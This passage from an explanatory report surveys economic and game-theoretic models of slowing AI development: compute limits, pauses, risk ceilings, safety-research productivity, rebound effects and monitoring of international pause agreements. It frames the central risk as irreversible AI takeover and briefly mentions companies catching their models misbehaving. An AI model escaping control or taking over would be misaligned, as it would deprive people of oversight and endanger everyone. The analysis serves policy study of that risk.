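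They then used OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability would then arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend suggests. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens during the slow period. If growth halves, a milestone that was one year away is delayed by one year, and one that was four years away is delayed by four.

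In one robustness check, adding human researchers to the model means that halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. In another, allowing for diminishing returns to compute raises the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven.

These delays are far longer than those from a 60-day wait, but the model leaves out the feedback loop behind the other estimates. It treats compute as the only bottleneck in research, so better AI researchers do not speed anything up. Whitfill and colleagues note that this excludes a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves itself rapidly without more hardware. The baseline is also dated. It extends a trend in which the time horizon doubled every seven months, and METR's estimate for Anthropic a year later was about twice the historical pace. The results still apply to a world where chips are the bottleneck, but they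 are of little use for one where AI researchers can make up for missing chips.

Gan's model is an intermediate case because it contains both a loop and a role for compute. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a lab that loses half its research compute still works at 71 percent of its former speed. Halving research compute from the start of the takeoff period delays TED-AI by 4.1 months. Freezing compute at its initial level delays it by 13.7 months, because the lab misses three doublings in the first 18 months and more after that. ChinaTalk makes the same point about rivalry with China, arguing that each step in capability takes a multiple of the previous compute, so giving up a large share sets a competitor back less than it seems to.

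All of these models take compute growth as given, but the money for chips comes partly from AI revenue. *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, includes this feedback. The model, built by the research group Epoch AI, has three linked modules. The first converts investment in chips, data centres and research into effective compute. In the second, training compute determines what share of work tasks AI can do, and the compute left for running models determines how many "digital workers" are available. The third calculates economic output, part of which is reinvested in AI.

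A compute limit in *GATE* would slow automation, which would lower output and reduce the money available for later compute, so the effect could outlast the limit. In GATE, a single planner, rather than companies competing for a lead, chooses all investment to maximise the long-run consumption of a representative person. In the basic version the planner knows the future, so it might respond to a temporary limit by preparing for its end. An optional add-on introduces uncertainty about what AI will be able to do, which tends to reduce investment. GATE also leaves out data as an input and productivity growth unrelated to AI, so it is better suited to exploring how investment responds than to estimating the length of a delay.

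### The rebound objection

If chips and ideas accumulate during a pause, development may speed up once it ends, making the total delay shorter than the pause. For example, Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of a pretraining run sets dangerous capabilities back by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Other research continues during the postponement, so the later run starts with better methods. annawang gives this "algorithmic overhang" as one reason to restrict the use of new models while letting training continue.

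The rebound from compute can be much larger in absolute terms. Suppose Gan's lab stops capability research for 12 months at the start of the takeoff period while its compute keeps growing. By the end of the pause it has four times as much compute, which doubles its research speed. It then completes the takeoff in 11.2 months instead of 18, so the 12-month pause delays the end of the takeoff by 5.2 months.

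The rebound depends on what the lab is allowed to do after the pause. Gan shows that a lab resuming a year late can follow its original path exactly, 12 months behind, if it devotes one eighth of its compute to capability research instead of one half. He calls this a replay. A regulator could also preserve the full 12-month delay by stopping compute from growing during the pause.

| Year-long pause in Gan's model | Delay to TED-AI |
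|---|---|
| At the start; usual research share afterwards | 5.2 months |
| From month 15; usual research share afterwards | 10.6 months |
| At the start; one-eighth research share afterwards | 12 months |
| At the start; no compute growth during the pause | 12 months |

The later pause loses less time to rebound because the lab has less research left to speed up. The feedback in GATE would also partly limit the rebound, since a pause that reduced AI revenue would leave less money for new chips. The size of this effect depends on investors, who might keep building data centres throughout the pause if they expected it to end on schedule.

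While a waiting period is in force, research stays behind by the same number of days. If a government lifts it during the takeoff, researchers immediately get the models that were still waiting, and progress speeds up. Replay avoids this jump by keeping the research share low until the takeoff ends, and it frees three eighths of the lab's compute for safety research.

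## Does added time lower the risk, and does it matter when it starts?

A development delay lowers risk only if somebody uses the time to make later models safer. Gan builds this condition into a model of a single frontier lab. The lab divides its compute among customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research, and a regulator limits how it can do so. The central unknown is safety productivity, meaning how much a month of safety research lowers later hazard, which nobody has measured.

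### From compute to hazard

The lab's compute, K, doubles every six months. A share i serves customers, a share x goes to capability research and a share s to safety research. At full speed, with no regulation, these shares are 45, 50 and 5 percent. Capability F follows the growth equation given earlier, without the lag: dF/dt = θ·10^F·√(xK). Safety knowledge S starts at zero and grows at

dS/dt = a·σ·y(s), with y(s) = 0.5 + 0.5·√(s/0.05).

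Here σ is the monthly growth of knowledge when safety research gets its usual 5 percent of compute. The factor a is productivity relative to the value that Gan fits, so a = 0.5 means the same research yields half as much. The multiplier y describes how learning responds to extra compute. Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, because it comes from studying models already in use. The other half has steeply diminishing returns. Moving all compute into safety research gives it 20 times its usual compute but makes learning only 2.74 times as fast.

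Capability (F) and knowledge (S) set the hazard rate, λ = [h(F) + k(F)·dF/dt]·e^(−S), where h is state hazard and k is step hazard, as before. Gan measures knowledge by the protection it gives, so adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard of every later model. In the basic version, lessons from weak models protect as well against strong models as against weak ones.

### Slowing down without learning

Suppose safety research achieves nothing, so that S stays at zero. The hazard can then be added up by capability level instead of by month. The lab spends 1/(dF/dt) months on each unit of capability, which gives

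H = ∫ h(F)/(dF/dt) dF + ∫ k(F) dF,

with both integrals running from F = 0 to F = 1. Speed appears only in the first integral. Slower development therefore adds state hazard, leaves step hazard unchanged and raises the total risk, as in the earlier example of a 24-month climb.

One rule in Gan's simulations limits capability research to 7.7 percent of compute and reserves 25 percent for safety, which delays the end of the takeoff by a year. If the safety research is worthless, this rule raises the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 80 percent. The 21-month lag on research models also delays the end by a year but raises the probability to about 92 percent, because most of the added time comes near the end, when the models in use are most dangerous.

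A complete pause can lower risk even without learning, because the lab moves through the later, more dangerous levels faster during the rebound. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to H during the wait and removes 0.201 afterwards, which lowers the probability from 75 to about 70 percent. If the pause starts after month 12.8, the wait adds more to H than the rebound removes. Counting on this benefit would be rash, because it assumes that the danger of each step doesn't grow disproportionately with speed, and Gan warns that a rapid catch-up could add risk.

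A badly designed rule can also create a waiting period in which nobody improves the model. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary paper that has not been peer reviewed, models two firms racing to release a product. After a firm declares its model finished, a regulator makes it wait before release and forbids changes to the model during the wait. If the wait is three months, each firm declares its model finished three months earlier, so the release date stays the same but the model gets three months less development. Qi assumes that longer development makes a model safer, so the public ends up worse off. This result depends on the ban on changes, whereas Amodei's proposed waiting period restricts the use of a new model in research but lets developers keep working on its safety.

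### Where the numbers come from

Gan takes five inputs from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which offers the first four "for the sake of example" and the last as its own estimate:

- a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months
- it carries a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover
- a safety-case regime, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, lowers that to about 40 percent
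- there are three frontier companies
- a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading country halted

Gan adds assumptions of his own, including an even split between state and step hazard and a hazard that rises steeply with capability.

He derives safety productivity from the gap between 75 and 40 percent. He treats the safety-case regime as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, with compute held constant and the usual safety share. H is 1.386 without the pause (75 percent) and has to be 0.511 with it (40 percent). The pause itself adds only 0.018 because the first model is fairly safe, so a year of research has to cut the original 1.386 to 0.493. That requires S to grow by 0.086 a month, which means each month of research at the usual share removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

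The weak point is Gan's substitute, which puts the whole year at the beginning, whereas the AI Futures Project wants most of the slowing to come late in the takeoff. If the year began at month 15 instead, safety research would have to be about four times as productive in his equations to reach the same 40 percent. The fitted productivity is therefore a guess about risk converted into a rate of learning, and the results below are fractions of that guess.

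### A risk ceiling with a deadline

Gan's regulator promises that the hazard rate will never exceed 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent a month for each of the three companies. It also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake. Gan chose the hazard ceiling so that, at the fitted productivity, a lab that slowed just enough to obey it would use exactly the 12 months allowed.

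Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, 57 times the ceiling. The lab would have to halve the hazard 5.8 times to reach the ceiling. With all compute in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months at the fitted productivity, so the lab needs at least 17.2 months of learning. The full-speed takeoff and the permitted delay together last 30 months. If the productivity of safety research is less than 0.57 (17.2/30) times its fitted value, no rule can bring the hazard down to the ceiling within the permitted delay.

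That minimum is optimistic because it assumes the lab puts all its compute into safety research, and such a lab would never develop the final model. Gan also constructs a policy that works. The lab does only safety research for the first 12 months, then replays the full-speed path a year late, using one eighth of its compute for capability research and the rest for safety. This policy keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. Most of the difference from 0.57 comes from step hazard, which doubles the danger at the last step and so requires one more halving. It is not known whether any policy works between 0.57 and 0.69. The policy leaves an 8 percent probability of catastrophe at 0.69 and 2 percent at the fitted productivity.

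If safety research is less productive than expected, a ceiling without a deadline can raise the total risk. With the full-speed risk held at 75 percent, halving the fitted productivity means that a lab that slows down to obey the ceiling is delayed by 25 months, and its total risk rises to about 82 percent. At a quarter of the fitted productivity, the delay is 52 months and the risk is about 95 percent. The risk rises because even a low monthly hazard adds up over so many months. If the underlying hazards are held fixed instead, weaker research also makes full speed more dangerous. At half productivity, the ceiling then lowers the risk from 94 to 88 percent, but with a delay of almost 33 months.

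### The cost of starting late

At full speed, a quarter of the cumulative hazard falls before month 15.1, and the rest falls in roughly the last three months. A quarter of the total hazard of 1.386 is 0.347, which corresponds to a 29 percent probability of catastrophe. A government that acts at month 15.1 acts after the world has already run that risk. A world that reached month 15.1 unharmed and continued at full speed would face a further 65 percent risk.

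Gan's formula for the value of a pause shows why an early start helps:

saving in H per month of pause = m·A − w.

Here m is the monthly growth of knowledge during the pause, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of standing still with the current model. As the takeoff proceeds, A shrinks because less danger remains for new knowledge to reduce, and w grows because the current model becomes more dangerous. If the lab moves its capability compute into safety research, the first month of a pause at the start saves 0.255. After month 16.7, pausing does more harm than good. If the lab gives all its compute to customers during the pause, that point comes at month 14.8.

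To calculate the saving from a pause of δ months, Gan multiplies the monthly saving by (1 − e^(−mδ))/m, because the hazard of waiting falls as the lab learns. A 12-month pause at the start, followed by a replay, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. The same equations give the results for pauses that start later.

| Start of the 12-month pause | Risk already run | Total risk of catastrophe |
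|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 0% | 15% |
| Month 6 | 4% | 19% |
| Month 12 | 15% | 31% |
| Month 15.1 | 29% | 51% |
| Month 17 | 52% | 81% |
| No pause | – | 75% |

*Fitted productivity, with 55 percent of compute in safety research during the pause.*

Every pause in the table delays development by 12 months. The first six months of action delay raise the risk by 4 percentage points, but the three months after month 12 raise it by 20. By month 17, a pause is worse than none, because a very dangerous model remains in use for another year. In Gan's equations, the lab can't withdraw that model and return to a safer one, which the AI Futures Project recommends when a company catches its models misbehaving. If withdrawal worked, a late pause would look much better.

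### The case for a later pause

The AI Futures Project wants most of the extra time late in the takeoff because moving too fast is more dangerous then and more capable AI systems can help with alignment. Gan tests the second reason by letting safety productivity triple over the takeoff. With this change alone, the best time to start the pause is still month 0. He also tests the assumption that half of what the lab learns on the first model has lost its value by the last. This alone moves the best start to month 2.1, but the gain over pausing immediately is negligible. With both changes, the best start is month 9.2, and the total risk is 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for pausing immediately.

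A plan to pause at month 9.2 leaves little room for action delay. If the pause starts at month 13.5 instead, the total risk is 32 percent, so acting about four months late loses more than waiting could have gained. The AI Futures Project warns that a plan to wait might go wrong. For example, the government could change its mind, or people might not agree that the Automated Coder has arrived until AI has passed more dangerous milestones. The group is confident that aggressive pacing should begin roughly when the Automated Coder arrives. Its members disagree about whether to begin it today, though all favour immediate trials of moderate pacing.

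The same disagreement affects the choice of rules. Compute floors, which reserve minimum shares for customers and safety research, add most of their time early, while a ceiling and a lag on research models add most of theirs late. Gan adjusts each rule to cause a 12-month delay and compares them under different assumptions about safety research.

| Safety research | Compute floors | Pause with safety work | Ceiling | Lag on research models |
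|---|---|---|---|---|
| As fitted | 16% | 20% | 65% | 68% |
| Half as productive | 40% | 40% | 96% | 81% |
| Half of early knowledge lost | 28% | 33% | 77% | 75% |
| Productivity triples during takeoff | 12% | 20% | 10% | 56% |
| More productive as compute grows | 4% | 7% | 1% | 39% |

*Total risk of catastrophe, against 75 percent at full speed. The pause is at its best start date, and the lab afterwards returns to its usual research share.*

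The ceiling gives the lowest risk in the last two rows, where later safety research is much more productive, but it's worse than no regulation in the second and third rows. Floors and early pauses lower the risk in every row, so they are the safer choice for a regulator who doesn't know which row's assumptions are true. Part of their advantage comes from moving compute into safety research, which the lag doesn't do.

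A slower takeoff somewhat strengthens the case for waiting. When Gan repeats the exercise with a 36-month full-speed takeoff, learning first remains best if early knowledge keeps its value. If half of that knowledge fades, the best time to start the pause moves to month 21.3, which gains about one percentage point over pausing immediately. The productivity any rule needs to keep both promises falls slightly, from 0.57 to 0.50 of the fitted value.

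### If the full-speed risk is lower

Many people would reject a full-speed risk of 75 percent. Gan reruns the scenario with risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent, still assuming that a year of safety work cuts the hazard by the same proportion. The thresholds stay at 0.57 and 0.69. The last three columns of the table apply his equations to the two start dates.

| Risk at full speed | Matching ceiling, per month | Risk run before month 15.1 | Total risk, pause from month 0 | Total risk, pause from month 15.1 |
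|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.0492 | 29% | 15% | 51% |
| 25% | 0.0102 | 7% | 3% | 14% |
| 10% | 0.0037 | 3% | 1% | 5% |
| 5% | 0.0018 | 1% | 0.6% | 2.6% |

The thresholds stay the same because Gan lowers the ceiling along with the full-speed risk, so the final model's state hazard is always 57 times the ceiling. A regulator with a fixed idea of acceptable risk would keep the ceiling at 0.0492. If the full-speed risk were then 5 percent, the final model's state hazard would be only about twice the ceiling, and just over three months of learning would bring it down far enough. Gan doesn't study this case. Changing the full-speed risk therefore doesn't change the comparison between early and late pauses, but it can greatly change how much delay a regulator needs.

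### What the delay costs

Gan measures the economic cost by the value of the services that customers lose. Under the policy that works from 0.69 of the fitted productivity, customers get no services for 30 months. They lose all of the value in the first two years but only 13 percent over five years, because services grow so quickly that most of the five-year value comes after the takeoff. With a 36-month takeoff, customers would wait 48 months and lose 43 percent of the five-year value.

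Better evidence about safety productivity would reduce the services lost under the policy. If the regulator could rule out productivity below the fitted value, the lab could learn for 7.5 months and then give 21 percent of its compute to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. This would reduce five-year services by 4.1 percent and two-year services by about half. The risk would be 8 percent, compared with 2 percent under the stricter policy at the same productivity. Gan doesn't assign a value to risk, so his model can't be used to judge whether the lower risk is worth the extra loss of services.

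The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts the cost in lives. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, therefore compares its development to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. He considers only the interests of people alive today. Suppose they have 40 more years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, the life expectancy of someone who kept a healthy 20-year-old's risk of death. If launching it now has a probability x of killing everyone, the launch raises life expectancy when

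(1 − x)·1,400 > 40,

which means when x is below 97 percent. This is a break-even point under generous assumptions about medicine. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33 percent.

Bostrom then lets safety improve while people wait. An earlier model, by Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, has a similar structure, but there the danger of waiting is the background risk to humanity as a whole. With ordinary deaths as the cost, waiting pays as long as the chance of a successful launch grows proportionally faster than people die. If the launch risk p falls at a continuous rate g, and people die at a rate of 1/40 a year, waiting stops paying when

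g·p/(1 − p) = 1/40.

In a simplified version of Bostrom's model with a starting risk of 50 percent, the best wait before launch is just under four years if safety work halves the risk every year. The best wait is about nine years if safety work removes 10 percent of the risk a year, and about 20 months if it removes 90 percent. If it removes only 1 percent a year, immediate launch is best, because too many people would die before the risk fell much. As in Bostrom's full model, an early launch is best when safety progress is either very fast or very slow.

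Other assumptions shift the best launch date. People who value extra years less as life gets longer should wait longer. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and should generally prefer an earlier launch. Bostrom also expects a burst of safety progress once researchers can study the finished system. In many of his scenarios, it is best to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deployment. He warns that a poorly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

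This seems to contradict Gan's result that late pauses are the most dangerous. The results differ mainly because the two models assume different levels of danger during the pause. In Bostrom's basic model, a finished but undeployed system adds no danger, so the only harm from waiting is ordinary mortality, about 0.2 percent a month. When he doubles that rate, the best pause becomes modestly shorter. In Gan's model, the final full-speed model has a state hazard of 0.60 a month even after the lab's usual safety work, nearly 300 times the ordinary death rate. Whether a late pause is sensible or reckless therefore depends on whether developers can contain the finished system.

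Gan's results can also be judged by Bostrom's standard. With a death rate of 1/40 a year, a year's wait is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a successful launch by about 2.5 percent. At a full-speed risk of 75 percent, a pause from month 0 raises that chance from 25 to 85 percent, so the deaths during the wait hardly affect the decision. At a full-speed risk of 5 percent, the same pause raises it from 95 to 99.4 percent, which is still more than enough. If the pause instead begins at month 15.1, the chance rises only to 97.4 percent, and the gain roughly offsets the deaths during the wait. These results assume the fitted safety productivity.

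In online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic argued that the life-year calculation assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems and omits things ordinary people care about, such as their children's happiness. The critic thought it had almost no relevance to policy but would be quoted in favour of acceleration. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the calculation's standpoint all things considered, but that it could be one component of a more plausible view.

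Bostrom writes in his preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he planned a second analysis from an impersonal perspective, which would also count future generations, but set it aside for length. That analysis could reverse the paper's advice. He showed in 2003 that when future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk.

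## What happens when a rival does not stop?

The lab in the previous section could delay development by at most 12 months, because a longer delay might let a rival country overtake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same constraint on governments. Safety measures may slow a country's AI development, and the trade-off is sharper if other countries do not seem to be adopting comparable measures. In his paper on pause agreements, Gan adds a second country to his takeoff model to estimate how long a leader can safely stop and how long two rivals can keep an agreement to stop together.

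### How a follower catches up

The second country, the follower, starts six months behind the leader. It does research of its own and also picks up methods that spread from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Its capability F_B grows at

dF_B/dt = own research + δ·(F − F_B),

where F is the leader's capability and δ is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Own research speeds up as the follower's compute grows and its AI improves.

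When the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to copy. It has to close the last part of the gap mostly through its own research, which is slow. A halted leader therefore stays ahead for longer than its lead in months suggests. If the follower's own research adds a constant amount a per month, and the gap is G when the leader halts, then

catch-up time = ln(1 + u)/δ, with u = δG/a.

For example, a follower that trails by 100 points and has been keeping pace six months behind gains 16.7 points a month. If 13.3 of those points come from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research, δ is 0.133 and u is 3.9. The catch-up time is ln(4.9)/0.133, or 12 months, twice the original lead. The follower closes the first half of the gap in just under four months and needs more than eight for the rest.

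Gan worked backward from the AI Futures Project's six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time to calculate how much the follower must be copying. In his full model, where research accelerates, copying supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. The follower's own research is then only as fast as the leader's would be with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute, which is surprisingly weak for a country six months behind. Nobody has measured the 81 percent, and the 12-month catch-up time depends on it. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up in 6 months, and one with as much compute as the leader would do so in 4.4 months.

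Because the follower copies so much, better security helps the leader more than slowing the growth of the follower's computing power does. Halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens it only to 13.3 months. Gan doesn't estimate the cost or feasibility of either.

### Pausing alone and pausing together

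The follower also adds its own risk. Gan applies the same hazard equation to both countries, but assumes that the follower's safety knowledge grows half as fast as the leader's does at full speed. The probability of a catastrophe somewhere is 80 percent if both countries race, 29 percent if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and does safety research, and 27 percent if both pause for 12 months.

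The follower's participation makes little difference to a one-year pause, but it makes a longer pause possible. A leader that pauses alone for more than 12 months loses its lead, whereas two countries that pause together keep the gap between them fixed. A 24-month mutual pause lowers the risk to 7 percent, and a 36-month mutual pause lowers it to 2.3 percent.

These figures depend on what happens after one country finishes its takeoff. Gan assumes that the danger then ends in both countries, for example because the winner uses its AI to intervene against the other's dangerous systems. He calls this a substantive assumption, not a result. If each country's danger instead lasts until its own takeoff is complete, the same 24-month mutual pause leaves a risk of 79 percent instead of 7 percent (a cumulative hazard of 1.56 instead of 0.07). The risk is higher because the follower goes on to build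 the most dangerous models with much less safety knowledge than the leader.

| Policy | Danger ends when one country finishes | Danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |
| Leader adopts compute floors | 41% | 86% |
| Leader limits research to older models | 87% | 97% |
| Leader adopts a monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |

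*Global probability of catastrophe in Gan's simulations. The compute floors give 5 percent of compute to capability research and 25 percent to safety.*

A leader that thinks both countries' dangers may last until they finish has a reason to share its safety research. Under that assumption, a one-sided pause leaves a 94 percent risk. The risk falls to 62 percent if the follower learns about safety as fast as the leader normally does, and to 47 percent if the follower keeps its slower programme but also adopts half of the leader's safety progress.

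### How domestic rules can raise global risk

The risk ceiling and the lag on research models, in the last two rows of the table, both lower the risk somewhat when Gan considers the leader alone. When the follower is racing, the ceiling raises the global risk from 80 percent to 97 percent, and the lag raises it to 87 percent.

The lag and ceiling rules both slow the leader mainly near the end of the takeoff. The follower keeps advancing and nearly catches up, so two countries operate highly dangerous models at once, one of them with little safety knowledge. Catastrophes that begin in the follower's programme account for 13 percentage points of the global risk in a full-speed race, 36 under the lag and 47 under the ceiling. Compute floors spread the slowdown over the whole takeoff, so the two countries spend less time near the top together.

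This result also depends on the assumption about when the danger ends. If both countries run to completion, the ceiling leaves the risk at 99 percent and the lag lowers it slightly, so neither rule increases it. Both are still poor choices, because compute floors do better under either assumption.

More caution by the leader doesn't always make the world safer. Gan finds that a leader using compute floors can cut capability research to 0.85 percent of its compute and still finish first. But its takeoff then lasts 47 months, and the global risk is 67 percent, compared with 41 percent when it gives 5 percent to capability research. Most of the added risk comes from the follower, which spends many more months at high capability.

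### Why an agreement runs out of time

Suppose both countries agree to a 36-month pause, but one might cheat. The other needs time to discover the secret programme and restart its own. Gan calls this time the response window. For a secret advance by the follower, he sets it equal to the catch-up time minus any time the leader needs to restart.

The longer a pause lasts, the less time a follower would need to catch up by cheating, even if nobody has cheated so far. Compute doubles every six months during the pause, so a secret programme that starts after 24 months has 16 times the compute of one that starts at the beginning, which makes its research four times as fast at the same capability. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two. Inspectors who needed ten months to find a secret programme would be quick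 enough if it began at the start of the pause, but if it began a year later, they would find it only after the follower had passed the leader.

To calculate how long the agreement can last, Gan assigns each country four payoffs:

- 2.5 if both countries pause
- 1.0 if both race
- 3.2 for a country that advances secretly without an answer
- 0.6 for a country that waits while its rival advances

He builds these from assumed values. In the first case, for instance, a half share of strategic control is worth 2 and survival is worth 1. With a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and a penalty of 0.2 for delay, the result is 0.9 × (2 + 1) − 0.2 = 2.5.

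Monitoring has to be strong enough to make cheating unattractive. If inspectors make m findings a month on average, a secret programme escapes notice throughout a window of w months with probability e^(−mw). A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it escapes and 1.0 if it is caught, because its rival restarts. Compliance pays at least as well when

e^(−mw)·3.2 + (1 − e^(−mw))·1.0 ≤ 2.5,

which means m ≥ 0.383/w. This is the deterrence condition, and it requires more monitoring as the window shrinks.

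The participation condition limits how much monitoring the countries will accept. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing, but monitoring that produces m findings a month reduces that benefit by 27m, so neither will agree to more than 1.5/27, or 0.0556, findings a month. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89, months. The follower's catch-up time drops below that in month 18.9.

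| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Cost of monitoring (limit 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 1.80 |

At month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections. Halving the cost of monitoring shortens the required window to 3.45 months, so cooperation lasts until month 31.8, when the remaining pause becomes too short for a cheat to catch up. Doubling the cost lengthens the required window to 13.8 months, longer than the countries have even on the first day.

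### How much the date can move

Deterrence gives weak protection in this model. At the minimum level of monitoring, a secret advance still has a 68 percent chance of going undetected until it is too late. Cheating is unattractive only because a cheat who is caught in time loses so much. A government would need six times as much monitoring to hold the chance of a successful breakout to 10 percent at the start of the pause. That would cost 5.2 in Gan's units, far more than the 1.5 that cooperation is worth.

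Action delay, the time the leader needs to restart after a finding, shortens the agreement further, by about four months for each month of delay. The last date for cooperation moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8 with a one-month delay, and to month 10.9 with a two-month delay.

Cooperation also depends on how dangerous a race is. Gan sets his payoffs by assuming that a race carries a 40 percent risk of catastrophe, half the 80 percent in his simulations. When he uses the simulated risks, a leader that discovers a secret advance would rather keep waiting than join such a dangerous race. Its threat to restart is therefore not credible, and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. After 6.1 months of safety research, the risk has fallen enough to make the threat credible, and cooperation is possible from then until month 10.4. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the threat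 works from the start, but the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

Rivals with similar compute have less time to reach an agreement. If the follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind, it catches up too quickly for any agreement at the baseline cost of monitoring, though one becomes possible at half that cost. By contrast, doubling the length of the full-speed takeoff to 36 months changes the date only from 18.9 to 19.1.

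Gan also has to assume that the leader loses its strategic position if the follower overtakes it, even briefly. In his simulation, the leader finishes the takeoff first even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits for the full 36 months. If finishing first were all that mattered, the follower would have little reason to cheat.

The shrinking window is more robust than any of these dates because it follows directly from growing compute. It would stop shrinking if the agreement also froze the follower's research capacity, since under the same equation the follower's catch-up time would stay at 12 months. Gan instead suggests making both countries do the same safety research and verify it, which makes cooperation more valuable and extends it to month 25.5. The pause in the AI 2040 plan is meant to last five years, so it would need several such improvements.

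### Is racing in a country's interest?

Gan's payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, unless monitoring changes the incentives. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents the AI race as even harder to escape. Both countries suffer the catastrophe whoever causes it, so the danger does not affect either country's choice between moving first and waiting. Both race only because they fear coming second. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing serves a country's interest, partly because it makes the opponent more likely to race too.

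*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026), a preprint from researchers at KU Leuven, the Future of Life Institute and other institutions, calculates when pausing becomes the better choice for a state. In its model, two states each choose to race or pause. Racing makes winning more likely but carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses makes a catastrophe less likely, so the risk affects which choice is better.

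Let C be the cost of a catastrophe, measured against the benefit of winning safely. A state pauses in response to a pausing rival if

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)]·(1 − e^(−B))·(1 − p) − 1,

and in response to a racing rival if

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)]·(e^B − 1)·(1 − p) − 1.

W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. The probability that racing ends safely, s, is 0.85. A state's chance of winning if both states make the same choice is p. B measures how much racing improves a state's chances, and is 1.5 in the preprint's main case.

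In a winner-takes-all contest, two equally capable states both race if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If it is more than 8.9 times as bad, both pause whatever the other does. Between these thresholds, each pauses only if it expects the other to pause, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of Trust. If the loser keeps some of the benefits (W = 0.7), the thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9. When one state is far ahead, there can also be a world of Subversion, in which the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

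The preprint argues that states increasingly fear a loss of control, citing open letters, opinion polls and new government institutes. These are evidence of concern, but they don't measure C. The model also makes pausing very attractive, because when two states pause, one of them still wins the race and its superintelligence is certain to be safe. This is closer to slow, perfectly safe development than to a moratorium. The game has only one round, so it can't show how long a pause would last. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that limit, and also that their race ends as soon as one state succeeds, which is the assumption behind Gan's 7 percent.

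Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, put time back in. Two firms can change speed at any moment while safety advances at a fixed rate g, with full racing speed set at 1. Danger arises only when the more capable firm is ahead of safety. If a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β, pacing along the safety threshold is better for both than racing when

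effective hazard > (1 − g)·(α − β).

The left side is the danger of racing, as a constant rate, and the right side is the profit growth that the firms give up. If racing made profits grow by 4 percent a year and safety advanced at half the racing speed, pacing would be better once the effective hazard exceeded 2 percent a year. But firms may still race when pacing would be better for both. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable at low hazard, either racing or pacing can be stable at intermediate hazard, and only pacing is stable at high hazard. Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. They study companies, but think the results might apply to the United States and China.

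### When regulation helps a race between companies

An early model showed that rules against unsafe development can do harm as well as good. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, simulated a population of developers who copy whatever strategy pays best. Unsafe developers work s times as fast as safe ones but suffer a disaster with probability p, which costs them everything they have gained. When the final prize is close and large, unsafe development by everyone pays s·(1 − p) times as much as safe development by everyone. Safety is therefore better for the group if

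p > 1 − 1/s.

Individual developers need a stronger reason to be safe. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe one and shares it with another unsafe one. Safe behaviour spreads under these conditions only if p exceeds 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, the two thresholds for the probability of disaster are 33 and 78 percent. Between them, developers choose to be unsafe although everyone would gain from safety, so regulation helps. Above 78 percent, developers are careful even without regulation. Below 33 percent, regulation does harm because it slows development that is worth the risk. That conclusion is hard to apply to loss of control over AI, because the basic model counts only the developer's own losses. An extension that spreads the losses among competitors gives similar results, but a disaster that kills bystanders would make much lower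 probabilities unacceptable. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, add that later models of this kind still concentrate on winner-takes-all races and leave out users, whose trust could speed up or slow down development.

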